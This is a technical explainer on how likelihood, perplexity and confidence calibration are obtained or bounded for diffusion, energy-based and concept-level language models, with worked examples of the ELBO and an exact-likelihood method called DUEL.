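# Likelihood, uncertainty and calibration in language models that do not predict one token at a time

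## What do next-token probabilities provide, and which models lack them?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. In practice, it is a neural network that has learned this distribution from a large corpus. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are autoregressive (AR), meaning that they generate one token at a time. Before each token, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, conditioned on all the tokens so far. Researchers use these probabilities to compare models, score answers and flag likely errors, and most text watermarks also depend on them.

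Some newer models do not predict one token at a time. Diffusion models start from a corrupted text and repair it over several steps, many positions at a time. Energy-based models score a whole text at once. Concept-level models predict a vector that stands for a sentence or a chunk of tokens, and a decoder turns the vector into words. These models either have no next-token probabilities or have token probabilities with a different meaning, so methods that rely on next-token probabilities need a substitute.

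### One short sentence

The AR factorization is the chain rule of probability, applied from left to right. For a text x of L tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Take "The cat sat down" as four tokens, with invented but plausible probabilities.

| Token | Context | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (start) | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| cat | The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
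| sat | The cat | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| down | The cat sat | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The product is 0.001, which is the probability of the whole sentence. Products of many probabilities soon become unmanageably small, so people add the logarithms instead. The sum here, about −6.91, is the sequence log-likelihood. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Here that average is 6.91 / 4, or about 1.73, and e to the power 1.73 is about 5.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5.6 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and in practice researchers compute it on large amounts of held-out text.

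A transformer, the standard architecture, computes the four distributions in parallel in one pass through the network, because its attention mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones. The result is the exact probability that the model would generate that sentence, since scoring and generation use the same conditional distributions.

The oldest use of next-token probabilities is comparing models. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AR model Llama 3 8B has a perplexity of 7.94 on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, the standard method gives only an upper limit on perplexity, 15.29. The two models also split text into tokens somewhat differently, which may make a per-token comparison even rougher.

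Multiple-choice benchmarks often use likelihood too. The test script appends each candidate answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and picks the candidate with the highest total, so the model does not have to write anything. Common policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning also need the likelihood of each text the model samples. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) note in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that this likelihood is intractable for diffusion models, which must use estimates instead.

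Temperature reshapes the distributions before sampling. The sampler divides the network's raw scores by a number τ and then converts them to probabilities. With τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the text more predictable and repetitive. Because temperature changes the probabilities, a reported confidence should come with the temperature used to compute it.

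Next-token probabilities also provide a measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output) in AR models. One group of methods combines the token probabilities of an answer into a single score, or uses the entropy of the distributions (their spread, which is zero when all the probability is on one token). Another samples several answers and checks whether they agree. Sampling works for any model that can produce text, but it multiplies the computation, which is a drawback for diffusion models because their main attraction is speed.

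Even an AR model gives the probability of a wording rather than the probability that the answer is true. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 0.35 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It's Canberra", 0.15 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney". The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.35, although the three correct wordings total 0.75. Long answers also tend to score lower than short ones because their probabilities are products of more factors. Even the 0.75 reflects what text tends to follow the question, so an error repeated often enough in the training corpus will be probable. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, for AR models as much as for the others.

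### How to grade a confidence score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right. It reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers are right. Of the 40 answers at 60% confidence, 24 are right, which is 60%, so they are perfectly calibrated. Of the 60 answers at 90% confidence, 45 are right, which is only 75%, so they are overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

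A score with a low ECE can still be useless. The model got 69 answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 69% would bring the ECE to zero without helping a user find the 31 wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because only the ranking matters, AUROC also works for signals that are not probabilities, such as the number of steps a diffusion model took to finish.

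The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also measures how well an uncertainty score ranks answers, and it suits tasks such as summarization, where an answer can be partly good. Answers are discarded one by one, the most uncertain first, and the average quality of the rest is plotted as a curve. PRR is the area this curve gains over random discarding, divided by the area gained by an ideal ordering that discards the worst answers first. It is 0 for random discarding and 1 for the ideal ordering. A negative value means that the score tended to rate better answers as more uncertain.

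The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It responds both to calibration and to how well the score separates right from wrong, as three ways of labelling the same 100 answers make clear:

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
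| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| 69% on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 75% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |

Changing 90% to 75% does not change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. The Brier score improves, and it is also better for the third labelling than for the uninformative second one, although both have the same ECE.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only at p = q. Absolute error lacks this property. With q = 0.75, its expected value is 0.75 − 0.5p, which is lowest at p = 1, so a forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative log of the probability that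 the forecast gave to what actually happened. Its average over the tokens of a text is the logarithm of perplexity, which is much of why perplexity has remained a common measure. A model without computable probabilities cannot be evaluated with the logarithmic score and requires another proper score.

### Masked diffusion

Most tests of uncertainty outside autoregressive models concern masked diffusion models. The best known is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Diffusion Models*). For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. The network, or denoiser, learns to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones.

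Generation starts from the prompt followed by a row of masks, whose length the user sets in advance. At each step the denoiser outputs a distribution for every masked position, and the sampler fills all of them. To move from time t to an earlier time s, the sampler then remasks a share s/t of these new predictions. With four tokens and four equal steps, the first step predicts four tokens and keeps one. In theory the sampler should choose which predictions to remask at random, but LLaDA's sampler often remasks those with the lowest confidence because this produces better text. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model, built from the weights of an AR model, that can also fill in tokens in any order.

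Masked diffusion models do have token probabilities, but each is conditioned on whichever tokens are already in place. In the AR example, "cat" had a probability of 0.05 given "The". A masked diffusion model might fill that position after "sat" and "down" are in place, or before anything else is, and the probability of "cat" will differ between the two cases. The relevant step is commitment, when the position changes from masked to a chosen token.

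Turok and colleagues divide each generation step between an unmasking policy, which picks the positions to fill, and a denoiser, which picks the tokens. The probability of a text is then a sum over every order in which the model could have produced it. Four tokens allow 24 orders if the model fills one at a time and 75 if it may fill several at once, and with a few hundred tokens there are too many orders to sum over. If the denoiser's predictions were the exact conditionals of one joint distribution, every one-at-a-time order would give the same product, so computing one would be enough. A trained network only approximates these conditionals, so it defines a different distribution over text for each policy. Researchers therefore use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is computable and never above the true log-likelihood, or compute an exact value for certain deterministic policies.

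Filling several positions at once causes another problem because the sampler draws each token independently. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sells" and "they sell". If each phrase is right half the time, the denoiser gives each pronoun and each verb form a probability of 0.5. Independent draws then produce a mismatched pair, such as "she sell", half the time, even though each token's probability is well calibrated.

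### Random tokens instead of masks

DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, starts generation from a "canvas" of 256 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 262,000, rather than from mask tokens, which it does not have (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). At each step, the denoiser outputs a distribution for every position, and the sampler draws a candidate token from each. The sampler accepts candidates in order of entropy, lowest first, until their summed entropy reaches a budget of 0.1, and fills the other positions with new random tokens. The loop ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most probable tokens have not changed since the previous step, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

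The sampler can still change a token after accepting it, so tokens are not committed one by one as in masked diffusion, and the whole canvas becomes final at once. The distribution at each position depends on the prompt, a signal that carries over the previous step's predictions, and the current canvas, which contains some noise that will not appear in the finished text. When the loop stops early, as it usually does, the output is the most probable token at each position rather than a draw from the distributions. Temperature also falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, and the last stage of training systematically lowers entropy so that the loop can stop sooner. It is hard to say which of the many values computed along the way should count as the probability of a given token. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, a bound on the likelihood exists for this kind of diffusion too.

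DiffusionGemma can also run as an ordinary AR model, because its weights fit the architecture of Gemma 4, the model it started from. In that mode it provides next-token probabilities for any text, and its benchmark scores fall between those of Gemma 4 and those of its diffusion mode. These probabilities describe how the model generates text in AR mode, and the diffusion sampler does not use them to produce its output.

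### Blocks

Pure diffusion needs a fixed output length, which is inconvenient for a chatbot. Block diffusion, which DiffusionGemma uses, writes blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion within each. *DiffusionGemma* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes how the model encodes the prompt, denoises a random block until it stops changing, encodes the finished block as new context, and starts on the next. A finished block cannot change. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for LLaDA, 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and 256 for DiffusionGemma.

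The chain rule also applies to blocks, so the probability of the text is the product of each block's probability given the blocks before it. Each factor is still a diffusion likelihood, with the problems described above. Smaller blocks make the model more like an AR model, and the upper bound on its perplexity moves closer to the AR value. On web text, Turok and colleagues report perplexities of at most 20.73, 21.68 and 22.27 for blocks of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, compared with an exact 17.54 for a comparable AR model.

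### Noise on vectors

Continuous diffusion models are trained to remove noise added to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a network. Only some designs produce token probabilities. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, distinguishes denoisers that output a probability for each vocabulary item from the more common kind, which predicts a clean vector directly. With the second kind, the sampler typically picks the vocabulary item nearest to the final vector, without ever computing a distribution over tokens.

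Likelihood is also easier to obtain from some of these models than from others. Some, such as Plaid and its 2026 successor RePlaid, take a likelihood-based approach to training. For many others, as Dieleman points out, likelihood and perplexity are hard to estimate under the model itself, so researchers use a separate AR model to score the samples. Those scores depend on the AR model's strengths and weaknesses as well as on the samples, and they don't measure the confidence of the model that generated the samples.

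### Energies and concepts

An energy-based model takes a complete text and returns one number, the energy. The text's probability is proportional to e to the power of minus the energy, so a text whose energy is lower than another's by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable. Calculating the probability itself requires the partition function, a sum over all possible texts, and with DiffusionGemma's vocabulary there are about 5 × 10²¹ texts of just four tokens. The energy also doesn't specify how to generate text. A common solution is to have another model propose texts and then select or reweight them by energy. Another is to start from some text and make many small random changes, accepting each with a probability that depends on the change in energy. If an AR model proposes the texts, its next-token probabilities are available, but they don't include the correction made by the energy.

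Many concept-level models are autoregressive in that they predict each vector from the vectors before it, but this does not give them next-token probabilities. The chain rule holds for the vectors, but each vector is a point in a continuous space, so the factors are probability densities. A network that outputs only a predicted vector or a random sample does not provide even these densities. Such a model also cannot assign a probability to every possible output, as a token model does, because there are far too many possible sentences. Dieleman notes that this is feasible for single tokens but not much beyond them.

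Even if the density were available, computing the probability of a text would require averaging, over all the vectors the model might have produced, the probability that the decoder turns each one into exactly that text. This is rarely tractable. A decoder that writes token by token does have next-token probabilities, but they are conditioned on the vector. They measure how well the wording fits the concept, and a decoder can assign high probability to its wording even when the concept was a poor guess. Large Concept Models, which predict sentence vectors, belong to this family. There is far less evidence on uncertainty for this family and for energy-based models than for masked diffusion.

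| Family | Sequence likelihood | Token distributions? | Conditioned on | Fixed token order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact | Yes | All earlier tokens | Yes, left to right |
| Masked diffusion | Bounded; exact under some deterministic unmasking policies | Yes, at masked positions | Prompt and tokens filled in so far, on both sides | No |
| Random-token diffusion | Bounded | Yes, at every position and step | Prompt and the whole noisy canvas | No, and tokens stay revisable |
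| Block diffusion | Usually bounded, block by block | Yes, within the current block | Finished blocks and the current state of this one | Between blocks only |
| Continuous diffusion | Bounded in some designs, unavailable in many | Only if the denoiser outputs vocabulary probabilities | Noisy vectors at all positions | No |
| Energy-based | Unavailable without the partition function | Not from the energy alone | Not applicable: one score for the whole text | No |
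| Concept-level | Usually unavailable | At most inside the decoder | The predicted vector and, in some decoders, earlier tokens | Often for vectors; for tokens it depends on the decoder |

### How widely people use them

AR models still make up most of the field, as Constantin reported in *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026). Diffusion is the alternative with paying customers. Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026, and its *Diffusion at Scale* lists early users in customer support, tutoring, data engineering and web navigation. Inception's earlier *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reported that thousands of developers and dozens of enterprises used the preceding version, and that usage had grown more than tenfold since that version's launch. Within weeks of DiffusionGemma's release, people had applied it to speech recognition and to drafting radiology reports, according to its technical report.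 Readers of radiology reports, at least, would want to know which sentences the model was unsure of.

Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as Inception's first model, but Kuleshov and colleagues write that discrete diffusion, which works directly on tokens, has not yet matched the leading autoregressive models in parameters, computing power and data.

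## How is the likelihood of a masked diffusion model bounded or computed?

The sum over unmasking orders has too many terms to compute directly, so researchers use two main methods. They can compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which assumes that the model fills positions in random order. If the sampler chooses positions by a fixed rule, they can instead compute the exact likelihood by following the only order the rule allows. The two methods often give noticeably different values for the same network.

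### The sum over orders

Let p(x, σ) be the probability that the model produces text x in the order σ. It is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability of picking those positions and the denoiser's probabilities for the tokens placed there. The likelihood is then

p(x) = Σ_σ p(x, σ)

If the policy picks one masked position at a time, uniformly at random, all L! orders are equally likely. The likelihood is the average of p(x | σ), the product of the token probabilities along order σ. A text of 20 tokens has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Many orders pass through the same intermediate states, so a program that reuses results needs only one network pass for each possible set of visible tokens, but a text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ such sets. *See Every Block Once* (2026), a November paper on post-training, still treats the sum as computationally prohibitive.

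Two tokens are enough to show what is at stake. Suppose the prompt is "The film is set in", two masks follow, and the text to score is "Los Angeles". With both positions masked, the denoiser gives 0.5 to "Los" in the first position and 0.2 to "Angeles" in the second. Once "Los" is in place, "Angeles" gets 0.8. If "Angeles" is in place first, "Los" gets 0.9. (All four numbers are invented.)

| How the model fills the positions | Calculation | Probability of "Los Angeles" | Perplexity per token |
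|---|---|---|---|
| "Los", then "Angeles" | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| "Angeles", then "Los" | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.36 |
| Random order | (0.40 + 0.18) / 2 | 0.29 | 1.86 |
| ELBO for random order | √(0.40 × 0.18) | at least 0.268 | at most 1.93 |
| Both at once | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 | 3.16 |

Every row uses the same network. The text is four times as likely under a rule that always fills the first position first as under a sampler that fills both positions in one step.

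### Why the orders disagree

The four predictions in the example contradict one another. Predicting "Los" first gives the pair a probability of 0.40, but "Angeles" has only a 0.20 probability of appearing in the second position, and a pair of words cannot be more probable than either word alone. If the predictions came from one joint distribution, the two orders would give the same probability. Raising the probability of "Angeles" from 0.20 to 0.444 would make them agree, since 0.444 × 0.9 is also about 0.40. The random-order likelihood and the ELBO would then be 0.40 too.

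Filling both positions at once would still give only 0.5 × 0.444, or 0.22, because the draws are independent. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates model error, which makes the result depend on the order, from sampling error, which comes from filling several positions together. Sampling error remains even if every individual prediction is perfect.

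An AR model cannot be inconsistent in this way because it supplies only as many probabilities as a joint distribution needs. If the vocabulary has two tokens and each text is two tokens long, a joint distribution over the four possible texts has three free numbers. An AR model supplies exactly three, one for the first token and one for the second token after each possible first token. A masked model supplies six, because it also predicts the second token with nothing visible and the first token given each possible second token. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) makes this argument for vocabularies and texts of any size. Nothing in the architecture forces the extra predictions to agree with the others, and *CONTESTS* (2024) constructs a two-word case in which one order gives 0.81 and the other 0.01. Training pushes the predictions towards agreement, because the loss is lowest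 when each of them equals the true conditional probability in the data.

Model error also explains why samplers avoid random order. An early mistake becomes part of the context for every later prediction, so the total error depends on which positions are filled first. Zhang and colleagues assume, with some empirical support, that the denoiser's error grows with the entropy of the prediction. From this they derive a bound on the total error that favours filling low-entropy positions first, and the advantage of this order increases as the model gets worse.

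### The evidence lower bound

Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, says that the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Applied to the random-order likelihood, it gives the ELBO:

log p(x) = log [average over σ of p(x | σ)] ≥ average over σ of log p(x | σ)

In the example, the logarithms of 0.40 and 0.18 are −0.916 and −1.715. Their average is −1.316, which corresponds to a probability of 0.268, while the logarithm of the true probability, 0.29, is −1.238. The difference, 0.078, is the Jensen gap. It tends to widen as the probabilities from different orders spread further apart, and it is zero only if every order gives the same probability.

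The ELBO is still an average over L! orders, but a random sample can estimate it. The obvious method is to draw an order and follow it from start to finish, which takes L network passes. A cheaper method takes one pass per sample. Consider the point in a random order when l tokens are still masked. The next position is equally likely to be any of the l, so the expected log-probability of that step is the mean over the masked positions. There is one such step for each l from 1 to L. Adding them up gives

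ELBO = average over l and over random sets of l masked positions of (L / l) × Σ log p(true token | visible tokens),

where the sum covers the masked positions. To draw one sample, pick l uniformly from 1 to L, mask l random positions, run the denoiser once, add up the log-probabilities of the true tokens under the masks, and multiply by L / l.

With "Los Angeles", masking both tokens gives log 0.5 + log 0.2, or −2.303. Masking only "Angeles" gives 2 × log 0.8, or −0.446, and masking only "Los" gives 2 × log 0.9, or −0.211. The last two average −0.328, and averaging that with −2.303 gives −1.316, as before. The true log-likelihood is −1.238, so two of the three possible estimates are above it. The bound applies to the expected value of the estimate, so a single estimate can be above or below the true value.

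Papers usually write the ELBO in another form, which is also the training objective. Estimating it means drawing a random rate t, masking each token with probability t, and dividing the summed log-probabilities of the masked tokens by t. The expected value is the same, but the estimates are noisier, because the number of masked tokens varies even for a fixed t, and a sample with a very small t gets a very large weight if any token is masked. Nie and colleagues therefore evaluate LLaDA by sampling the number of masked tokens directly.

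Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion*, measured how much a closely related estimator helps. It draws small values of l more often, in proportion to 1 / l, so that every sample has the same weight. Using LLaDA, they computed 15 separate estimates for each of 30 items from each of three question sets. With 128 samples per estimate, the variance fell from 70.97 to 11.57 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and from 19.77 to 4.93 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The lower HellaSwag variance is still large, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.4 in the log-likelihood, or a factor of about 30 in the probability of a single answer. Such errors average out over a large corpus, but they may decide a comparison between two answers.

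Preference training depends on such comparisons. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA on pairs of better and worse responses, using the ELBO in place of the likelihood. They proved that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and that for a fixed number it is best to draw a new masking rate for each sample rather than several maskings at one rate. They also used the same masks for the trained model and the fixed reference model, so that part of the noise cancels. Jeon and colleagues shared masks between two responses to the same prompt, which with 20 samples reduced the variance of the estimated log-ratio from about 16,500 to 2,300. Even with shared masks, the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference between the log-likelihoods. If the Jensen gap is wider for one response than for the other, the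 comparison can be wrong even with unlimited samples.

The ELBO also applies only to the text as a whole. It is a sum over positions, but each position's share is not the log-probability of that token. In the example, the share of "Los" is the average of log 0.5 and log 0.9, which corresponds to 0.67, and the share of "Angeles" corresponds to 0.40. Their product, 0.268, is the bound for the whole phrase, but neither number is its token's probability in any context the model encounters. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, tested whether this matters in reinforcement learning. On Sudoku puzzles, training that used each token's share as its likelihood improved at first and then collapsed. Training that used the ELBO of the whole answer stayed stable and reached the highest reward. The model barely learned with another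 common shortcut, which scores every token with the whole answer masked, as in the "both at once" row of the table.

*Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) derives an ELBO that need not assume a random generation order. The paper gives each position its own noise schedule, so that some positions tend to be generated before others. This can bring the assumed order closer to the one used in generation, but the ELBO is still only a bound on the likelihood.

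### An exact value for a fixed rule

Large masked diffusion models hardly ever generate in random order. According to Turok and colleagues, every report on a large model that they know of obtained its headline results with a deterministic rule for choosing positions, usually one based on confidence. Their method, DUEL (Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood), takes advantage of this. It works on an existing model without retraining:

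1. Mask the whole text to be scored, leaving only the prompt visible.
2. Run the denoiser, and apply the sampler's rule to its predictions to find the positions that the sampler would fill next.
3. Look up the probability of the true token at each of those positions, and add the logarithms to a running total.
4. Put the true tokens in place, even where the denoiser prefers others, and return to step 2 until no masks remain.

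The total is the exact log-likelihood because the sum over orders has only one nonzero term. Every other order breaks the rule at some step, so it has zero probability. Only the choice of positions has to be deterministic, and the sampler can still draw the tokens at random.

Several common rules qualify. A sampler may fill positions from left to right, or choose the position with the highest top probability (greedy confidence) or the one with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely tokens. It may also fill every position whose top probability exceeds a threshold. It must break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost position.

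The order depends on the text and on tokens that are not in the text. Suppose that in the example the denoiser's most likely token for the second position is "York", with a probability of 0.6. Greedy confidence then fills the second position first, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 for "Los". The exact likelihood of "Los Angeles" is then 0.18, which can be lower than the ELBO's 0.268 because the ELBO is a bound for a random-order sampler, not a greedy one.

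If the rule fills several positions per step, the result is exact for that sampler and reflects its mistakes. DUEL returns 0.10 for a sampler that fills both positions of "Los Angeles" at once.

### How much of the perplexity gap closes

Turok and colleagues first compared the perplexities of SEDD, MDLM and BD3-LM, a block diffusion model, with that of an autoregressive (AR) model trained on the same data with the same compute. The three diffusion models are research models with 110 million parameters each. In all these tests, the sampler filled one token per step within each block, by greedy confidence.

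| Model and test text | AR model | ELBO | DUEL | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, OpenWebText | 17.54 | ≤ 22.98 | 21.86 | 21% |
| BD3-LM with blocks of 16, OpenWebText | 17.54 | ≤ 22.27 | 20.76 | 32% |
| SEDD, One Billion Words | 22.83 | ≤ 32.68 | 31.51 | 12% |
| BD3-LM with blocks of 4, Penn Treebank | 81.07 | ≤ 96.81 | 83.94 | 82% |
| LLaDA 8B, Wikitext | 7.94 | ≤ 15.29 | 14.50 | – |
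| LLaDA 8B, Lambada | 32.40 | ≤ 39.04 | 36.00 | – |

On held-out text from the models' training corpora, DUEL closed between 12% and 32% of the gap. On some other corpora, the diffusion models already had the lower perplexity. On the rest, DUEL closed between 22% and 82% of the gap, though the 82% is an outlier and most of the figures are around 30%. DUEL gave a lower perplexity than the ELBO in 20 of 21 comparisons on unfamiliar corpora. It gave a slightly higher one for MDLM on Lambada, which is possible for the reason just given. The table has no percentages for LLaDA because its AR counterpart, Llama 3, was trained on different data and far more of it. On Wikitext, most of the difference between the two remains.

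The improvement combines the Jensen gap, which is the step from 0.268 to 0.29 in the two-token example, with the change of sampler, which is the step from 0.29 to 0.40. The perplexity tests cannot separate these effects because the exact random-order likelihood is unavailable. This may explain an apparent disagreement. Zhu and colleagues describe the bias of the ELBO as negligible for well-trained models, and Ou and colleagues call the bound tight in practice, while Turok and colleagues call it loose. The ELBO could be close to the likelihood of a random-order sampler but far from that of the greedy sampler people use.

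### From 16 times the compute to 9

An earlier scaling study by several members of the LLaDA team concluded that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as an AR model to reach the same loss (the average negative log-likelihood per token). The study used the exact likelihood for the AR model but the ELBO for the diffusion model, so the two losses are not directly comparable, as Nie and colleagues themselves later pointed out.

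Turok and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same released models, which range from 19 million to about 1 billion parameters and cover five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. They estimated the loss of the best model size at each budget, then fitted a curve to the five values. They reproduced the earlier result with the ELBO, but the ratio fell to between 9 and 10 when they used DUEL.

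At the largest budget, the AR loss is 2.436. The diffusion loss is 2.897 by the ELBO and 2.825 by DUEL, so the exact method removes only about 16% of the difference in loss. The effect on compute is much larger because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the fits, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, with a = 0.0626 for the ELBO and 0.0661 for DUEL. The extra compute needed is the ratio of the losses raised to the power 1/a:

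- ELBO: (2.897 / 2.436)^(1/0.0626) ≈ 15.9
- DUEL: (2.825 / 2.436)^(1/0.0661) ≈ 9.4

Part of the fall in the ratio comes from the slightly steeper curve, since the DUEL loss would give a ratio of about 10.7 with the ELBO's exponent. The main ratios are also extrapolations, because a diffusion model with 9 times the largest budget would lie well outside the tested range. Both estimates stay inside that range only at the smallest budget, where the ratio falls from 14.6 to 10.0. The direction of the correction seems reliable, but its exact size depends on a fit to five points.

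More importantly, the 9 comes from a scaling test that used left-to-right unmasking, one token at a time. Turok and colleagues chose this order because it is the closest to AR generation, which allows a clean comparison of what the two kinds of network have learned. But it is a poor choice for speed, because it needs as many steps as an AR model.

Some of their other results suggest how much the choice of order matters. Evaluated one token at a time on OpenWebText, a BD3-LM with blocks of 16 had a perplexity of 21.46 from left to right and 22.04 in greedy confidence order. The ELBO gave an upper bound of 23.52. Greedy confidence thus kept about 70% of the left-to-right order's improvement over the ELBO, measured in log-likelihood. If the same were true of the scaling models, the compute ratio would be around 11, though this is only a rough guess from one small model.

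Filling several tokens per step makes a much bigger difference. With greedy confidence, the same model's perplexity rose from 22.04 to 34.74 at two tokens per step and to 165.48 at eight. The increase from one token to two is about 0.46 in loss per token, roughly the difference between the AR model and the ELBO in the scaling test. Held-out web text is a hard case for parallel filling, because the replay must place the human author's words, whereas in generation the model mostly follows its own confident predictions. Even so, the figure of 9 is for a sampler that gives up parallel filling, the main advantage of diffusion, and fast samplers would probably compare much worse. The ELBO does not reflect these differences because it is the same for every sampler. DUEL perplexity varies with the sampler, so Turok and colleagues also used it to choose among samplers.

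### Multiple-choice questions

Better likelihoods should also help on benchmarks that pick the answer with the highest likelihood. Turok and colleagues scored LLaDA 8B on six multiple-choice tasks, using the ELBO with 128 samples and DUEL with two rules, again one token at a time. They kept only tasks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, since the order matters little in short answers.

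| Average over six tasks | ELBO | DUEL, greedy confidence | DUEL, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.3% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.594 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the right answer (lower is better) | 1.170 | 1.148 | 1.125 |
| AUROC | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.644 |

Both rules were more accurate than the ELBO on every task. The largest gain was on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where left-to-right scoring raised accuracy from 55.4% to 65.1%. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose by less than one point.

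Sampling noise, which DUEL does not have, may account for some of the gain. On the LSAT reading questions, the ELBO's accuracy was 43.9% with 32 samples, 52.0% with 64 and 55.4% with 128, the most tested, so it was still rising. Left-to-right scoring also did better on average than greedy confidence, the rule LLaDA normally uses, so the best order for ranking answers is evidently not always the order in which the model writes them.

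An answer's log-likelihood is a sum over many tokens, so converting the raw scores to probabilities makes the model severely overconfident. The researchers therefore fitted a temperature for each task and method on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. The Brier scores add up the errors over all the options, so their range is wider than for a single yes-or-no forecast. After this rescaling, both versions of DUEL had better Brier scores and log-likelihoods than the ELBO on all six tasks. The ELBO had the best AUROC only on PIQA. These gains show that the scores are more informative, but not that LLaDA's raw confidence is calibrated. An AUROC of 0.644 also means that the scores only weakly indicate which answers are wrong.

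### Where the exact method does not apply

DUEL requires that the same visible tokens, or the same history of steps, always lead to the same choice of positions. It does not cover samplers that choose positions at random, for example in proportion to confidence or by sampling from a learned policy. For these samplers, the likelihood is again a sum of many terms.

DUEL also does not cover samplers that reopen a position after filling it, such as those that remask tokens from earlier steps to correct mistakes. LLaDA's standard sampler remasks only predictions from the current step, which is the same as choosing which positions to keep. DUEL can handle this as long as confidence means the highest probability at each position. If the sampler instead ranks positions by the probability of the token it drew, the choice of positions becomes random. Kuleshov and colleagues' overview of current open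 models lists remasking and self-correction for both the LLaDA and Nemotron families. When such features are on, DUEL no longer gives the likelihood of the sampler in use. DiffusionGemma is excluded altogether because its tokens stay revisable.

The standard calculation also leaves out temperature and similar adjustments that the sampler makes to the token distributions, because it uses the network's unmodified probabilities. AR perplexity has the same limit.

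Whether DUEL or the ELBO is faster depends on the length of the text. DUEL needs one network pass per generation step, while the ELBO needs one per sample, however long the text is. In tests by Turok and colleagues on 1,024-token passages, DUEL took 11.2 seconds per passage for MDLM, more than 1,300 times as long as the 0.0085 seconds for a one-sample ELBO. For BD3-LM, which can store its work on finished blocks, DUEL was 56 to 60 times slower. On the multiple-choice tasks, DUEL was 1.2 to 4.5 times faster because it needed only 18 to 29 passes per answer, against 128 for the ELBO. DUEL suits short answers and final evaluations, but it is too slow for monitoring a training run.

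### When the training loss is exact

Jeon and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the ELBO, proving that the training loss of a masked diffusion model is an exact expression for the negative log-likelihood. They argue that researchers have been wrong to regard it as merely a bound. The proof adapts a classical result from information theory that relates the information destroyed by noise to the error of the best possible denoiser. As the masking rate rises, information about a text disappears at a speed equal to the smallest achievable prediction loss at that masking rate, divided by the masking rate. Integrating this from no masking to full masking gives the full negative log-likelihood.

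The theorem assumes an optimal denoiser, one whose every prediction equals the true conditional probability in the data. Every order then gives the same product, so the Jensen gap is zero, as in the two-token example when 0.2 became 0.444. The theorem gives the probability of the text in the data, which equals the probability that the model would generate the text only because the optimal denoiser has learned the data perfectly.

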